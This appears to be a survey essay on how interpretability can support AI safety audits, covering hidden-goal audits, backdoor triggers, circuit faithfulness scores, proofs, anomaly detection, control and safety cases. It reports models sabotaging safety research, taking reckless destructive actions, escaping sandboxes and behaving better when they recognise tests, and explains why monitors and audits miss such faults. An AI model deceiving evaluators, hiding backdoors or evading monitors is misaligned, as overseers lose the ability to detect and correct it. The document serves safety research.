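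The contest is weaker evidence about access than it may seem, because only one team lacked access and the teams may have differed in skill. The hidden aim may also have been easier to find than one that a model picked up gradually from ordinary training. The researchers taught it partly through invented documents that described the reward models' errors. A team with the data could find those documents by searching, but ordinary training data might not contain any like them.

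Guo and colleagues used the same idea in their much smaller audit, where Qwen3-14B judged whether a model's training data had contained toxic comments. They trained one model on toxic comments from a public dataset and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and showed Qwen the text, the model's continuation and the descriptions of the autoencoder features.

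Even with five features, Qwen's accuracy rose by only 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05), although the value to an ideal reasoner had already levelled off at three features. A gain this small could still help an auditor, who can combine many judgements about the same model. If each judgement is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 judgements will be right about 98% of the time. But if the errors come from a misleading feature description, they may all be in the same direction, and more judgements won't help.

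With only two models, the experiment also can't show that the features reveal toxic training in general, because they might reflect some other difference between the two. Chen and colleagues trained many models for their test of faulty data for a similar reason. Qwen was also told to judge whether the model was toxic or harmful, which is not quite the question it was scored on. The experiment is a good demonstration of how to measure what an explanation adds to an audit, but nobody had tried to hide anything, so it provides little evidence about audits where someone has.

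An audit can tolerate errors in its explanations as long as each suspicion is easy to test. It fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the test then dismisses a correct suspicion. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations than GPT-6 Astra showed. An audit also fails if its methods cannot detect a whole class of goals. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to claim that no hidden goal exists than for someone looking for a fault.

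### Whether success on the task is enough

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend judging all interpretability work for safety by how well it does on measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They advise trying simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and using complicated ones only if they do better.

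The team's own experience supports comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones. Earlier in 2025, it had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar result from the AxBench benchmark, where rewording the instructions or training the model further often steered its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A researcher who measured only how faithfully an autoencoder reproduced the model's activity would have missed these results.

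Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks it is still worth trying to fully understand how networks work, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues agree with much of the pragmatic programme, but argue that alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, so no one can fully establish it without interpretability. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field, each with its own goals and trade-offs.

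Guo and colleagues favour testing on concrete tasks, but they think recent pragmatic work leaves the choice of task too vague and doesn't establish how much improvement is possible on it.

For alarms, the pragmatic position seems right. A company that wants to catch sabotage should prefer a probe that catches more of it to a circuit diagram that catches less. But a probe's test score measures only how well it catches misbehaviour that somebody thought of and knew how to produce. People discovered Astra's poor work on safety research by noticing odd results in their own projects. The best practical argument for the ambitious approach is that knowing how a model works might help researchers predict which cases a monitor will miss, though nobody has yet shown that this works on a model as large as Astra.

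In the meantime, developers can make their tests more informative by reporting a monitor's worst result across different kinds of tasks as well as its average.

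## Safety uses that need an accurate account of the mechanism

A false alarm about sabotage by an agent takes the company a few minutes to clear up by reading the log. A wrong claim that a model has no hidden goal is harder to correct, because a company that believes it will probably stop looking for one.

Developers want explanations they can rely on for three other purposes. They may want to predict what a model will do in a situation they can't stage, such as a real chance to copy itself to another company's servers. They may want to flag an answer that looks ordinary but was reached in an unusual way. They may also want to cite an explanation in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. The bank's engineer could follow leads that were right 5% of the time because she checked them. Someone who acts on a claim without checking it needs *r* to be above *C*/(*B*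 + *C*), a threshold very close to 1 if a mistake would be a disaster.

### A fault on one input in 10,000

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's output on 99% of inputs, and the model has a fault that acts on one input in 10,000. The explanation is wrong on about 100 of every 10,000 inputs, and the fault could be behind any one of those errors, so a developer can't tell from the score whether the fault exists. Even a score of 99.99% would allow one error in 10,000, which could be the fault. If the model handles a million tasks a day, the fault will act about 100 times a day.

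More testing can find a fault like this if the test inputs resemble the real ones. By the rule of thumb for planted faults, 30,000 random tests without an incident would make a developer about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. But a fault may appear only on a particular input, called a trigger. If the trigger is one sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and no feasible amount of random testing is likely to find it.

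Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can audit a model for such triggers, or backdoors, by black-box testing alone. In the worst case, no one can. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal. For one simple kind of model, they showed that even someone who reads all the weights can't detect it. Inspecting a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee detection either, although a backdoor that arose by accident should be easier to find than one built with cryptography.

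An explanation can still help us predict how a model will behave in cases unlike those tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between believing a model because of its track record, as one might believe an oracle, and believing it because of the content of an explanation. A track record covers only cases like those in the past. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model multiplies by looking up answers in a table that stops at 100 × 100. She can predict that it will fail at 101 × 7 without trying it. A tester who had tested only numbers below 100 would have seen perfect accuracy and expected the model to get 101 × 7 right.

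### What a circuit's score hides

Researchers usually grade a circuit by the share of the model's performance it recovers when they disable everything else:

share recovered = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅))/(*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is an average measure of performance, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is the model with everything disabled.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known circuits, found in an early language model called GPT-2 small. The model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The average lead was 3.56 for the whole model and 3.10 for a circuit of 26 components called attention heads, so the circuit recovered 87% of the whole model's lead.

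An average like this can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the right name leads by 2 on one prompt and 8 on another in the full model, but by 8 on the first and 2 on the second in the circuit. Both average 5, so the circuit scores 100% despite being wrong about both prompts. The score also depends on how researchers disable the components outside the circuit, for example by setting their outputs to zero or to an average. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor choices of this kind changed the scores considerably.

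Backup components are a more serious problem for a claim that a behaviour is absent. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that copied the right name, other heads that normally did little took over much of the copying. A circuit that omitted these backups could still score well while the model ran normally. But a developer who disabled that circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour might find that the model could still produce it.

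Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether both changed in the same way. The circuit did fairly well when they picked the heads at random, but much worse when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. The second result matters more to a developer who wants to rule out a mechanism.

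Scores for much larger models are harder to interpret. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activity at one point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the explanation lost much of what the last 90% of the training had added. The lost part may well include the model's rarer and more advanced abilities, which a safety team most wants to know about.

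### Matching the model's own computation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on the concepts it has learned. They call an ideal description of these computations the network's ur-explanation, and a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Their layer-by-layer comparison of activations is based on this idea.

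Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers already know the implementation, but a list of every multiplication in the network, though perfectly accurate, would not help them. They want an explanation of the algorithm that is much shorter than the network but detailed enough to run as a program, with stages they can locate in the network's layers.

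This is one of the strictest standards available, but it applies only to a particular range of data. If that data doesn't contain the trigger for a backdoor, an explanation could match every activation at every layer and still leave out the backdoor.

The standard also assumes that people can understand the network's algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if it were false. They accept that a network may sometimes have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. If a model's bad behaviour came from many small rules, there might be no short description of it.

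Causal abstraction is a related standard that tests an explanation by intervening on the network. An explanation passes if every change to one of its variables has the same effect as the corresponding change to the network's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by swapping activations between two runs of the same network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that it first adds *x* and *y*, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *z*. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and gets 6, and on (4, 5, 7) and gets 16. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces that group's activations with those from the second run. If she is right, the group now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds *y* + *z* instead, it contains 5 + 7 = 12, and the output will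 be 1 + 12 = 13. If the group isn't used in the sum, the output will stay at 6. The ordinary outputs, 6 and 16, are the same in all three cases.

Researchers often report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, so the problem with averages applies here too. The test also depends on how freely researchers may translate between activations and the variables in the explanation. Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with a complicated enough translation, almost any network can be made to match almost any algorithm. They even got a perfect score on the Mary and John task for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A developer who presents a causal abstraction as evidence therefore has to justify the translation as well as the score.

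### Proofs from mechanistic accounts

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) into proofs of minimum accuracy. They trained 151 of these networks to name the largest number in a short list, and tried 102 ways to construct a proof.

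In the main version, the list had four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. One can prove the network's accuracy exactly by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works, but this would be impossible for a large model. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the network worked. It paid more attention to larger numbers and copied the number it attended to most. One can measure how strongly each number attracts attention and how reliably the network copies it, then work out which lists the network must get right even if every unexplained part of it pushes toward a wrong answer.

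The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. But shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy. The networks were right more than 99% of the time. One type of proof guaranteed over 90% accuracy on average, and a much shorter type guaranteed a little over 80%.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3, and 100 of these errors can each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If they vary independently, they will typically add up to about 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the answer will stay correct. But a proof has to cover the case where all 100 lower the lead, which would reduce it by 10, and a large model has far more than 100 of these errors.

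Later work has extended the method to harder tasks, but the networks are still tiny. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks trained to combine two shuffles of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. They got no useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, although researchers had found those explanations convincing. This is perhaps the best argument for using proofs to test explanations.

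Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a less demanding alternative in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which is to assume quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example, that would allow an estimate of 1 instead of 10. That assumption is sensible for ordinary errors but risky for a backdoor, which may consist of many small effects that all push the same way when the trigger appears.

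Even a successful proof of this kind would not show that a model is safe. A guarantee of 90% accuracy on the lists still allows errors on 1.7 million of them. The largest number in a list also has an exact definition, but nobody has a formula for "has no hidden goal" that a proof could use.

### Flagging an answer with an unusual cause

A developer may not need a full account of a model to notice that it has done something in a new way. Paul Christiano (2022) described this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK*. In a typical example, an AI system guards a diamond and reports through a camera. Normally, the picture shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the system lets a thief take the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens, the picture looks the same but has a different cause.

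The developer starts with an explanation of why the picture shows the diamond on ordinary days. When a new picture arrives, she checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If it does not, she raises an alarm, even if she has no idea what happened.

The explanation has to be both complete and specific. If it fails to account for some ordinary pictures, most of the alarms may be false, but that is tolerable if she can easily send someone to look in the vault. An explanation that is too vague is worse. "The camera usually shows the diamond" fits the photograph as well as it fits the real diamond, so she would never get an alarm. Unlike the company that uses a probe to find a few more bad chats, she is relying on the absence of an alarm to mean that the diamond is safe.

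### Whether safety requires this kind of understanding

Two models with different goals may behave the same way in every test. This is a reason to take seriously the claim by Orgad and colleagues that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability. For example, a model with a hidden goal might recognise the tests and pass them 90% of the time, while a model without one would always pass. If the chance of a hidden goal was 5% before testing, a pass would lower it only to about 4.5%. More tests won't help much if the model recognises those too.

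Ryan Greenblatt doubted that mechanistic interpretability would fill this gap. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written discussion with Neel Nanda and others, he pointed out that existing explanations left much of a model's performance unexplained. He took this as a sign that the field was far from its more ambitious goals, and he saw no convincing account of how it would solve problems such as auditing for deception. Raising an explanation's score from 50% to 99% would be a great scientific achievement, but in the one-in-10,000 example the fault could still be in the last 1%.

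Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, reached a similar view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Researchers usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with, their tools introduce errors, and a model may have many weak features that they never examine. Failing to find deception is therefore poor evidence that there is none. Outside testing can fail too, since a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Nanda expected neither approach to be highly reliable and recommended using both.

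In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues say the field still has not settled when mechanistic understanding is necessary. They think behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned, but say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for such cases either. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks.

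These positions can be reconciled. Orgad and colleagues describe what it would take to *fully* establish alignment, while a developer deciding whether to use a model only needs to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Greenblatt and colleagues studied one way to do that in *AI Control* (2023), using safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to defeat them. A model that can't reach the internet or run code without approval is less dangerous whatever its goals are. Such safeguards work best while a model is weak enough to contain, so they may only postpone the need to understand the mechanism.

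The usual reply to the doubts is to use several imperfect methods together. As with the probe and the chain-of-thought monitor, this works only if they miss different faults. Let *q* be the share of faults that defeat every method, and let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the chances that each of three methods misses one of the other faults. If those misses are independent, the chance that all three methods miss a fault is

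*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*₁*m*₂*m*₃.

If each method misses 10% and *q* is zero, only one fault in 1,000 gets through. If *q* is 2%, about 2.1% get through. A fourth method that is equally good but has the same blind spot would lower that only to 2.01%, so the developer would gain more by reducing *q*.

A high *q* most likely comes from something the methods share. A behavioural test and an audit of internal activity may both fail if the model detects that it is in a test and its bad behaviour never becomes active. Methods tuned on the same planted faults may all miss other kinds of fault. Planted faults give a better estimate of *q* if an outside team designs them to defeat all the methods at once.

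### What safety cases ask of explanations

Engineers wrote safety cases long before frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the safety objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the system and conditions the case covers.

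If an explanation matches the model only on the data that researchers examined, a safety case should not rely on it for other data without a further argument.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for the part of a safety case that claims a system is interpretable enough. The developer has to support three claims:

- The method is right. It explains the correct thing and is faithful enough to the model.
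- The context is right. The explanation reaches the people who need it, at the time and in the place they need it.
- The format is right, so those people can understand it.

When an explanation is needed can depend on the context. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. But an explanation given after an accident comes too late to prevent it. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, adds that where an accident is unacceptable, a project may have to prioritise transparency that lets people predict the system's behaviour.

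Ward and Habli illustrate the template with a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network uses the map to make a diagnosis. Clinicians work in a similar way, so they can follow the system's logic even though nobody has explained either network. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, since it is the system's logic itself.

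When one network draws a map of a scan and a second network makes the diagnosis from that map, a clinician who compares the map with the scan is checking something the diagnosis depends on. A heat map can't guarantee this. But the first network's map doesn't show how the second network reaches its diagnosis, so the clinician can't tell from an unusual but correctly drawn map whether the diagnosis will be wrong. The claim that clinicians can follow how the system works is therefore well supported, but the claim that it will not misdiagnose rare conditions would need a different argument.

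The template requires a suitable level of fidelity but leaves the developer to set it. Ward and Habli also warn that a high fidelity score isn't enough, citing research on how explanations that match a model closely can still mislead. Such explanations may fail to capture causes, quite different explanations may match the model equally well, and a small change to the input may produce a very different explanation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety on their own.

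Safety cases for the most capable models are much further from complete. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of arguments that a hypothetical model would not sabotage its developers' work, including one that relied on mechanistic interpretability. Ideally, such a case would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers thought none of their sketches fully succeeded.

On 29 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for training its models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines are based on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1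 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists highlights including worst-case stress tests, checks on whether models recognise evaluations, approval by senior leaders and a root-cause analysis of each incident.

Most of these measures either test behaviour or limit damage regardless of its cause. Root-cause analysis would most clearly benefit from an accurate account of the mechanism, because a company that misidentifies the cause and then retrains the model may only train it to hide the symptom. Mowshowitz thinks the whole list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

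OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolating its models from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which directly tests one of its several layers of defence. To learn about *q*, OpenAI would also have to count how often a model that escapes its sandbox gets past the monitors.

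Recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, cite evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The card also reports that the model often recognised evaluations but did not always say so. Both findings concern something present in the model rather than something missing from it.

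Anthropic checked the reassuring results of its behavioural audits of Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test and repeating the audits. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than the original audits suggested.

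Anthropic also suggested a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, so it would ask this in real use too. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would need to know what the suppressed representations do. If they stand for suspicion in general, suppressing them would make any model easier to misuse, whether or not it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Mowshowitz adds that the intervention made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on awareness it did not express. A safety case that cited the repeated audits as proof of good behaviour in real use would therefore have to show that the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested as well as its mentions of tests.
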